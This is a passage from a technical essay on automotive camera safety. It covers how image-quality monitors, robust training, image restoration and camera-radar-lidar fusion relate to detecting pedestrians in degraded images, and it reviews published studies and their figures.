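Published monitors are far from achieving even this rate. When Becker and colleagues set their monitor's threshold so that 5 percent of clean images caused an alarm, it still missed 26 percent of the mildest degradations and 9 percent of the strongest. At 108,000 clean frames an hour, that threshold would cause 5,400 false alarms an hour. To catch 95 percent of the mildest degradations, they had to accept false alarms on 57 percent of clean images.

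Because degraded images are rare, most alarms would also be false. If 1 percent of frames are mildly degraded and the monitor catches 74 percent of them, 10,000 frames would produce 74 correct alarms and 495 false ones from the 9,900 clean frames. Only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several bad frames in a row. NVIDIA's software, for example, reports a change only when it lasts. This removes isolated false alarms but not groups of them, which occur because whatever triggers one, such as the shadow under a bridge, is usually still there in the next frame. If false alarms were independent, five in a row at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would practically never happen.

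Waiting also delays the alarm. If the monitor detects every degraded frame, five frames take about 0.17 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 2.8 metres. If it detects only 74 percent of them, independently from frame to frame, it needs an average of about 14 frames to get five detections in a row. The delay is then almost half a second, or nearly 8 metres. An alarm on any four of the last five frames would be quicker but would cause more false alarms.

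The right delay depends on how long a degradation lasts. Mud may stay for hours, so an extra second matters little when deciding whether the lens needs cleaning. Low sun may blind the camera for only three seconds, so an alarm that arrives after one second misses a third of that time. A car could use a short delay for cautious measures, such as slowing slightly, and a longer one for withdrawing the function.

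### How to judge a monitor

Ferreira and colleagues require the monitor to keep the system out of dangerous states, leave it available as much as possible, and run within the vehicle's limits on time and computing power. AUROC does not directly measure any of these.

Much research tests whether a monitor recognises images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues prefer to test whether it recognises the network's actual errors, because the network can process an unusual image correctly and still make mistakes on ordinary ones. They cite an earlier benchmark in which most monitors designed to detect unfamiliar images raised many false alarms and missed many errors when tested this way.

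A quality monitor's alarms can be judged by whether the image is outside the tested quality range or by whether the detector fails on it, and both tests have merit. If an image is outside the tested range, the safety case has no evidence that the detector works on it, even if the detector finds every pedestrian. An alarm is then justified, though a driver would consider it false. Widening the tested range would remove such alarms without changing the monitor's measurements. An alarm is unjustified if the image is within the range and the detector works on it.

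Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) show in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* how differently researchers can judge a monitor when they account for its effects on the car. They trained four monitors to predict when a detector would miss an object in images from the BDD100K driving dataset. The inputs were weather, road type, time of day, and simple measures of brightness, contrast, clarity and blur. A fifth monitor raised alarms at random. The table counts only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead, and all figures are shares of the test images.

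| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses left | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| The researchers' own fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but only by raising needless alarms on three-quarters of the images. The fuzzy rules, which sort images into overlapping groups that people can interpret, rarely raised needless alarms but caught none of the dangerous misses. Salvi and colleagues had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, and they argue that this left little for the monitors to improve. When they counted all missed objects, not just dangerous ones, the statistical classifier and the decision tree did no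 better than the random monitor.

The exact figures need caution because they are inconsistent. Every monitor was tested with the same detector and images, so the misses caught and the misses left should add up to the same total for each, but the totals range from 0.38 to 0.57 percent. The results may be poor because most images in the dataset are not badly degraded, and because a detector often misses a car that is small or partly hidden, which no measure of signal quality can reveal.

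Neither the health index nor the degradation manifold has had such a test. A manufacturer could do one by running the monitor on video from cars with clean and dirty cameras, marking every pedestrian the detector missed within stopping distance, and counting how many of those misses followed an alarm that left the car enough time to brake.

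## The case for depending less on camera quality

Specifying the camera and monitoring it do not reduce the image quality the detector needs. Many computer vision researchers would rather change the detector, or the sensors used with it, so that a poor image does less harm. This weakens assumption A2 in the detector's contract, because a detector that needs less contrast can work with a poorer camera signal.

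One way to depend less on camera quality is to widen the tested quality range to include worse images. The other is to add sensors such as radar and lidar (a laser scanner), which fail under different conditions than cameras do.

### Training on degraded images

The simplest way to widen the range of image quality a network can handle is to train it on degraded images as well. Engineers use software to add blur, noise or fog to clean, labelled photographs. The labels stay valid because a pedestrian in the photograph is still in the same place. The network has to find the pedestrian in both versions, so it learns to rely on features that survive the degradation, such as the outline of a body rather than the texture of a coat.

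*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) introduced an early benchmark of how well object detectors handle degraded images. It applies 15 artificial corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to three image datasets, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. Developers may not train on any of the 15, so the benchmark tests detectors on degradations they have never seen. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time, fell from 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images to 12.2 on corrupted ones.

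The researchers then repainted each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which changes the textures but keeps the shapes. The table shows the detector's average precision on Cityscapes after each kind of training.

| Training images | Clean images | Average over 15 corruptions | Densest simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
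| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 |

*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* objects that robust training works only up to a certain level of degradation and makes the network worse on clean images. The loss on clean images was serious when the detector trained only on repainted images. When it trained on both repainted and clean images, the loss was almost zero on Cityscapes and 1.7 points on COCO's everyday photographs. The objection about the level of degradation is stronger, since even the best of the three detectors scored less than half as well on corrupted images as on clean ones.

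Michaelis and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which training an image classifier on one type of corruption did not help it with other types. A detector trained on simulated rain may therefore perform no better when there is salt on the windscreen. So a manufacturer relying on this method still needs a good list of degradations, and it is difficult to make such a list complete.

### Where detectors stand in 2026

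Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images from the BDD100K dataset. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from the ACDC dataset. The table shows how much of its clear-day average precision each detector lost, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

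| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five on clear days, missed 45 percent of people by day and 64 percent at night.

Differences between the two datasets, as well as weather, must contribute to these losses. In the fog column, YOLO11m scored slightly higher than on clear days, although fog doesn't make people easier to see. The datasets perhaps differ in how large or how crowded the objects are. The night figures also give all four classes equal weight, although the night images contain only 22 trucks. YOLO11m lost 91 percent of its score for trucks but 35 percent for people. When Michaelis and colleagues compared day and night within BDD100K, Faster R-CNN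 lost 28 percent, by a stricter measure of precision. For a detector trained on daytime images, the loss from darkness is probably nearer to 28 percent than to 50 or 60 percent.

Newer designs alone have not solved the problem. Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on increasingly corrupted photographs, and all four lost accuracy steadily. A good score on clean images is also an unreliable guide to robustness. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranks 11 models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. In simulated snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. One model rose from seventh to second, and another fell from sixth to last.

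### Larger pretrained detectors

Some researchers expect larger detectors to be more robust. The backbone of a large detector, the part that extracts features from the image, has typically already learned from a huge and varied collection of pictures. Developers then need comparatively few driving images to adapt it.

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of pretrained detectors on blurred, distorted and pixelated photographs. Robustness correlated much more strongly with model size (0.68 to 0.78 on COCO) than with the amount of pretraining data (0.35 to 0.42). On pixelated images, the largest version of the GLEE detector kept 84 percent of its average precision, while the smallest kept 50 percent. The YOLO-World models, which are designed for speed, kept 14 to 27 percent.

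The detector in *DINOv3* (2025) is an extreme case. Its backbone has 7 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the whole of GLIP-T, one of the smaller models in Pathak and colleagues' study. Its average precision was 65.6 on ordinary COCO photographs and 66.4 on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in conditions such as sketches, cartoons and bad weather. But a car has to run its detector many times a second. At roughly two operations per parameter for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, one 1,280 by 720 image takes about 50 trillion operations. Processing 30 images a second therefore takes about 1,500 trillion operations a second, a heavy load for even one of a car's several cameras.

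Size also helps least with distant pedestrians, who matter most here. Pathak and colleagues found that degradation most affected objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. With the lens assumed earlier, an adult at 50 metres covers 47 by 16 pixels, which is a smaller area.

Adapting a pretrained detector to driving can make it less robust. When Pathak and colleagues retrained all of GLIP-T on BDD100K, its score rose from 21.4 to 26.9 on foggy Cityscapes images, but fell from 40.5 to 36.4 on DAWN's photographs of real rain and from 46.6 to 3.0 on COCO. A car has little use for most of COCO's categories, but the loss in real rain matters. The researchers got better results by freezing the detector and training only a small addition, mainly in the early layers, where degradation does the most damage. This version scored 28.2 in fog, 41.3 in real rain and 33.4 on COCO.

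Skipping the adaptation does not solve the problem either. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), the pretrained detector Grounding DINO scored 34.3 percent on foggy Cityscapes images without adaptation. A method that combined Grounding DINO's general knowledge with a detector trained on driving scenes scored 52.9 percent.

### Restoring the image before detection

Engineers can leave the detector unchanged and put a second network in front of it to remove haze or brighten dark images. They train this network on pairs of images, one clean and one artificially degraded.

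Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, tested this with YOLOv8 and two restoration networks, ConvIR for haze and Retinexformer for low light. The table gives YOLOv8's mean average precision.

| Test images | YOLOv8 alone | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated haze | 54.3 | 80.5 |
| Real haze | 45.3 | 49.3 |
| Simulated low light | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| Real low light | 50.0 | 47.6 |

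Restoration improved detection by 26 points on simulated haze but only four on real haze, and it made detection worse in real low light. Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to a difference in the networks' sensitivity, meaning how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. The detector was nearly ten times as sensitive as the restoration network, so errors in the restored image that are too small for a person to see can change what the detector reports.

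One proposal is to train the detector's early layers both to restore the image and to find objects. With this training, YOLOv8 reached 53.2 on real haze and 54.5 in real low light. Much of the improvement came from training on degraded images. In the same experiments, a YOLOv8 trained on those images without a restoration task scored 49.3 and 51.6, which was as good as separate restoration in haze and better in low light. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier studies that restoring images first generally does worse than training directly on bad-weather images.

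Restoration can still help if it suits the conditions. *ADAM-Dehaze* (AlHindaassi, Alam and Karray, 2025) sorts each image into light, medium or heavy fog and then sends it to a network built for that density, with reported gains of up to 13 points. A poorly matched method can be worse than no restoration. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) reports that methods that left haze or artificial textures in aerial photographs lowered the detector's score by 3 to 8 points. Choosing the right method for each image requires an estimate of how degraded the image is, so the car still needs a quality monitor.

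### How much fog leaves to find

Training and restoration can only use what is still in the image. For fog, a simple calculation shows how much that is. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), the foggy version of Cityscapes uses the Koschmieder model:

brightness in the image = brightness of the object × e^(−βd) + brightness of the fog × (1 − e^(−βd))

Fog adds the same light to a pedestrian and to the background at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them is multiplied by e^(−βd), where d is the distance in metres and β describes how strongly the fog scatters light. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this distance is about 3/β.

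In fog with 100 metres of visibility, β is 0.03. At 50 metres, 22 percent of the contrast remains (e^(−1.5)), and at 100 metres, 5 percent remains. The pedestrian's coat and the road, which differ by 20 units of light in clear air, differ by 4.5 units at 50 metres and by one unit at 100 metres.

Whether a detector can use such a small difference depends on the noise. Suppose that each unit is one photon, as in the earlier example, and that the fog has a brightness of 200 units. At 50 metres, the noise on each pixel is about 13 units, nearly three times the difference. But averaging over the roughly 750 pixels an adult covers reduces the noise to about 0.5 units, almost ten times smaller than the difference, which a well-trained detector may be able to use. At 100 metres, the adult covers only about 180 pixels, and the averaged noise is about as large as the difference. No amount of training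 would let a network find this person reliably in a single image. More light or combining several frames would increase the distance at which detection is possible, but there would still be a limit.

The densest fog in the 2019 tests had a β of 0.02, which corresponds to 150 metres of visibility. Training on original and repainted images recovered 7.5 of the 17.7 points that the detector had lost in that fog. Better training may recover some of the remaining loss, but not all of it, because the images lack some of the information the detector needs.

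### Sensors that fail differently

Another sensor can supply information the camera did not receive. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive sensors, which collect energy from the surroundings, from active sensors, which send out their own.

| Sensor | What it records | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Camera (passive) | Visible light | Darkness, glare, fog, dirt |
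| Thermal camera (passive) | Heat radiation | People about as warm as their background |
| Radar (active) | Echoes of radio waves | Coarse detail, especially far away |
| Lidar (active) | Reflections of laser pulses | False points from snowflakes, few points on distant objects |

In track tests by Perez and colleagues, darkness hampered the camera but not the radar, which shows the appeal of depending less on camera quality. A thermal camera needs no daylight either, but ordinary windscreen glass blocks the heat radiation it records, so it is mounted outside, where it gets dirty.

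Simon Burton of Bosch argued in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018) that radar and cameras working in parallel can compensate for each other's weaknesses, but only if engineers understand the limits of each sensor and of the algorithms that process its data.

Suppose a radar echo indicates a 50 percent probability of a pedestrian, and the camera reports nothing. A clean camera misses 5 percent of pedestrians, and when nobody is there it correctly reports nothing 99 percent of the time. The probability of a pedestrian is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5 percent, and the car might reasonably drive on. If mud has raised the camera's miss rate to 80 percent, the probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.99), or about 45 percent, and the car should brake. A fusion system that doesn't account for the mud will still use the 5 percent miss rate and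 underestimate the probability of a pedestrian.

Fusion networks learn such weights from data instead of calculating them from known miss rates, but they have the same problem. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a good sensor with a corrupted one can give a worse result than using the good sensor alone.

Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) argue in *SARFusion* that one weight per sensor is not enough, because a sensor's reliability also varies from object to object. A distant pedestrian may reflect only a few laser pulses and still be recognisable in the camera image, while lidar may locate a nearby car better than the camera can. Their network estimates the overall conditions from the sensor data, examines the data around each possible object, and then relies on the camera, the lidar or both for that object. They train it by deliberately degrading one sensor and rewarding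 the network for choosing the other, so how well it chooses depends on the range of degradations used in training.

### Fusion with a dirty or missing camera

Two studies tested BEVFusion, a widely used network that combines camera and lidar data in a single map seen from above. Both used nuScenes, a dataset of city driving. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) took patterns of real lens dirt from another dataset and blurred the parts of each image that the dirt would cover. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) removed all the camera images. It also retrained the network on three versions of every scene: one with both sensors, one with lidar alone and one with cameras alone.

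| Test | Mean average precision, sensors intact | Camera dirty or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone, dirty (Kumar and colleagues) | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Cameras and lidar, cameras dirty (Kumar and colleagues) | 68.5 | 65.7 |
| Cameras and lidar, cameras missing (Essl and colleagues) | 66.9 | 56.4 |
| The same after retraining (Essl and colleagues) | 67.4 | 64.5 |

With lidar, dirty cameras lowered the score by only 2.8 points. Lidar alone scored 64.7 in Kumar and colleagues' tests, so the blurred images still contributed a little. Opaque mud would probably be worse than blur. Removing the cameras completely lowered the standard network's score by 10.5 points. The missing camera data explains only part of that drop, because the network had not been trained to work without cameras. The network retrained with randomly missing sensors lost 2.9 points. Such training needs few resources and seems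 well worth doing. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also used it, reports that its network kept 85 percent of its average precision without cameras and 67 percent without lidar.

These scores cover the detection of objects such as cars and pedestrians. They don't cover the colour of a traffic light, which lidar and radar cannot detect, so a car with a muddy camera needs another camera to identify it.

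### When sensors fail together

Both studies degraded one sensor and left the other intact, but real weather can degrade both. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark based on nuScenes, simulates fog and snow that affect cameras and lidar at the same time.

Essl and colleagues also tested their retrained network on this benchmark, using the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size and speed. The network scored 0.697 with both sensors intact and 0.696 without cameras, but only 0.357 in fog that affected both sensors and reduced visibility to 50 metres.

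The design of a fusion network makes some difference to its robustness. Of the five networks that Beemelmanns and colleagues compared, the most robust, CMT, was trained with sensors randomly missing. The second most robust, SparseFusion, processes each sensor's data in a separate branch before combining the results. DeepInteraction, which mixes data from the two sensors early and gives both equal importance, was among the least robust.

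Heavy spray behind a lorry is a similar case, because it coats both the windscreen and the lidar's window and fills the air with drops that scatter the light that both sensors rely on. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor misses 2 percent of pedestrians in clear air and 50 percent in spray, and that spray occurs 2 percent of the time. Each sensor misses about 3 percent on average. Both miss the same pedestrian 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.54 percent, of the time, and nearly all of these joint misses occur in spray. This rate is about six times the 0.09 percent that an engineer would get by multiplying the two averages.

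Radar works better than a camera in spray and fog because its waves are much longer than the drops are wide. However, it can ice up in the same cold fog that blurs the camera, as in the example from the 2018 safety case.

### The camera-only position

Tesla, the best-known defender of driving with cameras alone, removed the radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with their eyes and that roads, signs and signals are designed for vision, so any system that drives well has to handle vision well. When radar and cameras disagree, the car has to choose between them, and Musk thinks cameras are so much more precise that the effort is better spent on improving vision. Leaving out sensors also makes each car cheaper, so the manufacturer can sell more cars and collect more training data. Musk has also said that Tesla's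 network uses raw sensor values rather than a processed image.

Some of the evidence supports this position. Fusion can make perception worse when one sensor is corrupted, and a network that has never trained without its cameras performs badly when it loses them. Using raw sensor values would also avoid losing information in the image signal processor, though information would still be lost in fog or at the windscreen.

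But retraining removed most of the harm from a missing camera, so that harm is a weak argument against a second sensor. Disagreement between sensors is also useful. If radar detects an obstacle where a muddy camera shows an empty road, the conflict is a sign that something is wrong, and a camera-only car would not get that sign. The comparison with human drivers can also be used against camera-only cars, because people have many crashes in fog and at night. US regulators have been investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility since 2024. A camera-only car depends on A2 more than any other, since nothing else on board can make up for a poor image.

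### What remains of the assumption

Robust training lowers the limit in A2 but doesn't remove it. In fog with visibility V, a detector that needs a share c of the original contrast can find a pedestrian up to a distance of

d = V/3 × ln(1/c)

With 100 metres of visibility, a detector that needs half of an object's original contrast works up to 23 metres, and one that needs a quarter works up to 46 metres. Each further halving of the required contrast adds 23 metres, or 1.4 seconds at 60 km/h, until noise hides the remaining contrast. The extra distance can decide whether the car stops in time, but the manufacturer still has to know where the new limit lies and whether the image is within it.

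Extra sensors change the assumption more thoroughly. The safety case can then claim that at least one sensor able to detect the pedestrian is working within its tested range, and that the fusion system can identify which one. The camera signal no longer always has to be good enough, but the manufacturer needs more evidence. It has to know the limits of every sensor, monitor the condition of each, and measure how often fog, spray or ice degrades several at once, which separate tests of the camera, radar and lidar cannot show.

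## How well measured quality predicts missed objects

All three approaches depend on a limit for camera signal quality. A factory scraps cameras that fall short of it, a monitor raises an alarm when an image falls below it, and robust training lowers it. The limit protects pedestrians only if the detector starts to miss them at about that quality. If measured quality doesn't predict which images the detector fails on, neither a specification nor a monitor can support the safety case.

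### What a useful measure must do

A useful quality measure falls before recall does, giving the factory or the car time to act. It also needs to work with different detectors, because a manufacturer may replace the detector several times during a car's life. And it needs to respond to damage in the part of the image that shows the pedestrian, not just to damage in the sky. These properties are hard to combine. The health index in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* gave early warning for seven of twelve simulated degradations, but it followed the detector's performance more closely for some degradations than for others.

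Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics*, give a similar list. A measure should react to changes in imaging conditions, work without a clean reference image, correlate with the network's performance, and require no knowledge of the particular network. They also explain why a quality score may not correlate with performance. The score and the network's answer both come from the same image, but they vary together only if they depend on the same features of it. For example, a score might respond mainly to grain in the sky, while the detector relies on the outline of a person's legs. The score could then drop with no change in the detector's performance, or stay the same while the detector fails.

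### Refractive power, MTF and the Strehl ratio

Windscreens are the best-studied case. Wolf and colleagues show that refractive power, the traditional criterion, misses one kind of blur entirely. Glass delays light by slightly different amounts in different places. Let W be this delay, expressed as a distance, at horizontal position x and vertical position y. Refractive power is the curvature of W, and the industry specifies it in two directions:

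horizontal refractive power = ∂²W/∂x²

vertical refractive power = ∂²W/∂y²

In oblique astigmatism, W = c × x × y, where c is a constant. Along any horizontal or vertical line, W changes linearly, so its curvature is zero. A supplier who measures only in these two directions will therefore miss the defect. But the glass acts as a converging lens along one diagonal and a diverging lens along the other, which blurs the image. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this defect affected the recognition of road signs.

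The MTF reflects this blur, but it may be a poor guide to how a network performs. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* simulated windscreens with random amounts of defocus and astigmatism and ran two networks on the blurred images. One was HRNet, a public network that labels every pixel as road, person, car and so on. The other came from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, and also finds vehicles, traffic lights and signs. HRNet performed differently with windscreens that had the same refractive power, and with windscreens that had the same MTF at 0.25 cycles per pixel, the frequency at which suppliers have begun to set requirements. The CARIAD network showed a similar pattern.

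To quantify this relationship, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, trained another pixel-labelling network on driving images recorded without a windscreen and tested it with 1,331 simulated combinations of defocus and astigmatism. They used Chatterjee's rank correlation, which is near 0 if two quantities are independent and near 1 if one completely determines the other, even if the relationship is curved. The correlation was 0.54 for the MTF at 0.25 cycles per pixel and 0.75 for the Strehl ratio, which is the area under the whole MTF curve divided by the area for a perfect lens.

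The Strehl ratio predicts missed objects better than a single MTF value because strong blur can make the MTF curve drop almost to zero and then rise again. A badly defocused camera may turn stripes of one width into even grey and still show slightly finer stripes with some contrast. A single point on the curve can fall in such a dip or on the bump after it, whereas the Strehl ratio uses the area under the curve, which covers both. Wolf and colleagues accept the single MTF value for mild aberrations, where the curve falls steadily, but reject it for strong ones, which they consider typical of cars.

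In *MTF as a performance indicator for AI algorithms?*, Müller and Braun (2023) tested networks that detect and outline cars and pedestrians. Strong aberrations clearly lowered performance, but small differences in MTF, of the size that production tolerances might cause, did not correlate satisfactorily with average precision. This is compatible with the earlier result, although the two seem opposed at first. A very blurred camera is clearly worse than a sharp one, but a single MTF value does not predict how much worse. Among nearly perfect cameras, labelling every pixel may be sensitive enough to register small differences that have no consistent effect on finding whole objects. Müller and Braun's result is more of a problem for a factory, because the cameras near its inspection limit differ only slightly.

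In the tests with HRNet, blur also lowered the network's accuracy faster than its confidence. This is further evidence that a network's confidence cannot replace these measures.

### When moderate degradation costs little

Some detectors tolerate a loss of quality. In *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025) of General Motors compared four shapes of aperture, the opening that lets light into the camera. They simulated the effect of each shape on about 41,000 computer-generated road scenes with traffic signs and traffic lights. A plus-shaped aperture gave a higher MTF than the usual round one everywhere in the image, but it did not improve detection. For the smallest objects, which include speed signs more than 51 metres away, no aperture was significantly better than any other at any noise level.

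The researchers also added the noise that a real camera produces when it amplifies its signal. They report that detection hardly suffered up to an amplification of 40 decibels (a factor of 100) and dropped clearly at 48 decibels (a factor of about 250). But between no amplification and 40 decibels, average precision fell significantly in three of the 12 combinations of aperture and object size for which they give figures. With only five training runs per setting, the significance test could easily have missed a small loss in the other nine.

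*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) covers a wider range of quality, but its images are satellite pictures of ships, not road scenes. The researchers blurred the images, added noise and reduced the resolution, then trained three small detectors at each quality level. The table shows average precision for different values of the MTF at the finest pattern the sensor can record. Each pixel covers one metre, and noise stays at its normal level.

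| MTF at the finest pattern | NanoDet | YOLOv5s | YOLOX-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| 0.10 | 27.1 | 38.3 | 33.6 |
| 0.03 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.015 | 24.4 | 33.2 | 31.7 |
| 0.010 | 24.1 | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| 0.005 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

The MTF value falls by a factor of 50 from the first row to the last, but the detectors lose only 13 to 21 percent of their scores. The choice of frequency explains part of this. By the study's MTF formula, a coarser pattern with eight pixels per cycle keeps 77 percent of its contrast in the first row and 29 percent in the last. A ship many pixels long remains visible at that contrast. The loss also varies by detector, and two of the three score higher at 0.010 than at 0.015. With one training run per setting, these reversals may be due to chance.

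Both studies trained a new detector for each quality level. This is the right test for an engineer who is choosing a camera and will train the detector on its images, so a manufacturer could use the results to justify a cheaper lens. The results are too optimistic for a car whose camera gets worse after the sale, because its detector was trained on better images, so they cannot justify leaving a scratched lens in place.

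### Scores for people and scores for detectors

Most image-quality scores that a monitor could calculate while the car is moving predict how people would rate a picture. Drenkow and Unberath tested four such scores, including BRISQUE, on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 75 combinations of corruption and severity. They tried to predict from the score alone whether each of three image classifiers would name the object correctly. The AUROC was between 48 and 60 percent, so the scores were little better than guessing.

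This could be because some photographs are hard to classify even when they are clean. To even out differences in content, the researchers also averaged over 50,000 photographs for each combination, but the rank correlation between score and accuracy was still no higher than 0.43. They tested only classification, so detectors might behave differently.

Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, tested 20 detectors on 250 degraded versions of each of 5,000 COCO photographs. They used ten types of degradation and varied the severity separately for the main objects and the background. They rated each image by combining the detectors' accuracy with their consistency, meaning how far they reported the same objects as in the clean photograph. The table shows how well several scores predicted this rating.

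| Score | Needs the clean original | Rank correlation with the detectors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, based on differences between pixels | Yes | 0.32 |
| SSIM, based on local structure | Yes | 0.44 |
| DISTS, based on learned features | Yes | 0.53 |
| HyperIQA, trained on people's ratings | No | 0.45 |
| MANIQA, trained on people's ratings | No | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18, trained on the detectors' ratings | No | 0.75 |
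| RA-MIQA, trained on the detectors' ratings | No | 0.81 |

A car could use only the last four. ResNet-18 is a small, standard network, so most of the improvement over MANIQA seems to come from training on detectors' results instead of people's opinions. The researchers' own design, RA-MIQA, adds comparatively little.

The correlation of 0.81 overstates how well the score predicts missed objects because it includes consistency, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in both the clean and the degraded image is perfectly consistent. For accuracy alone, the correlation was 0.74 for RA-MIQA and 0.38 for MANIQA. RA-MIQA did worst on fog (0.66) and changes in contrast (0.72), and much better on pixelation (0.89) and noise (0.88). Salt on a windscreen in low sun mainly reduces contrast, so it belongs with fog and contrast changes.

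Slight degradations were also harder to score than severe ones, because different detectors react to them less consistently. They were harder to recognise, too. When Becker and colleagues used MANIQA's score to separate mildly degraded images from clean ones, its AUROC was 53 percent, barely better than guessing, so it could not be relied on to warn of degradation before it became severe.

### Where the damage falls

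A quality score for the whole image can be a poor predictor of how well vision models perform on it, as two images from the study by Wang and colleagues show. The models scored 0.98 on an image with an SSIM of only 0.32, where 1 means identical to the original, but 0.05 on an image with an SSIM of 0.81. In the second image, the degradation was severe on the object and mild on the background. Across the whole collection, performance fell quickly as damage to the object increased and only gradually as damage to the background increased.

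A score for the whole image can also fail to reflect small blemishes on the sensor, or the blur near the edge that *SOLAS* measured. RA-MIQA takes account of where the damage is, but in the tests it received only the central part of each image. Applied unchanged to a 1,280 by 720 image, it would shrink the picture and then discard at least 44 percent of its width, so its score could not reflect dirt in front of a pedestrian stepping in from the side.

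Even a perfect local measure of quality could not predict recall on its own, because recall also depends on how large the pedestrian appears. In the crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues, the detector missed small pedestrians far more often than large ones in the same set of videos. Size was also the most consistent factor in the satellite study. When each pixel covered two metres instead of one, which halves a ship's length in pixels, the average precision of YOLOv5s fell by a mean of 6.7 points, nearly as much as it fell over the whole range of MTF values in the table.

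*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) suggests a way to account for object size. The system uses fisheye cameras on traffic signal poles. Its developers measured recall as a continuous curve against the area an object covers in the image. In their simulations, they used this curve to set the probability that the system would miss a pedestrian or cyclist of a given size. A carmaker could measure a separate curve at each level of signal quality. It could then set a quality limit for 50 metres using the recall for people who appear as large as they would at that distance.

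### Combined degradations and failed cameras

Real cameras often have more than one defect. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* tested obstruction and windscreen distortion because they are always present and independent of each other. Their effects on detection did not simply add up. The combined loss can be smaller or larger than the sum. Suppose that dirt makes the detector miss 20 percent of the pedestrians it would otherwise find, and distortion makes it miss 10 percent. If the two act independently, the combined loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent, which is less than the sum of 30 percent because some pedestrians are counted in both losses. But if many people are only just recognisable through the dirt, a little distortion may make the detector miss them as well, and the loss could be 40 percent.

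*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* found its lowest scores when severe blur and severe noise occurred together. All three detectors did worse with both than with either alone. A camera could therefore meet separate limits on sharpness and noise and still produce images that are too poor. To allow for this, the manufacturer can make each limit stricter or set a joint limit that permits more noise only when the image is sharper.

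Ceccarelli and Secci tested a much wider range of defects. They wrote software that imitates camera failures such as broken lenses, dead pixels and missing colour processing, and applied it to KITTI street scenes in 130 configurations. They then ran six detectors on the altered images. The detectors showed common trends, with some failures causing serious harm and others almost none. This is encouraging for a quality measure that has to work across detectors, but only if the measure also responds to the harmful failures. Banding, for example, adds parallel lines with sharp edges to the image, which might even raise a simple sharpness score.

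The researchers also injected failures into the front camera of a simulated self-driving car, and found that these could make the car misbehave. Unlike a test on single images, a simulation can show errors building up or correcting themselves, because a failure that changes the car's steering also changes the scene in the next image. Image quality therefore predicts crashes even less reliably than it predicts missed objects. Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the data to rate the risk of each failure credibly, so they ranked failures only by the harm they do. Because they published the software and the images, a manufacturer could calculate its chosen quality measure for all 130 configurations and check whether it falls wherever detection gets worse.

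### From a recall curve to a threshold

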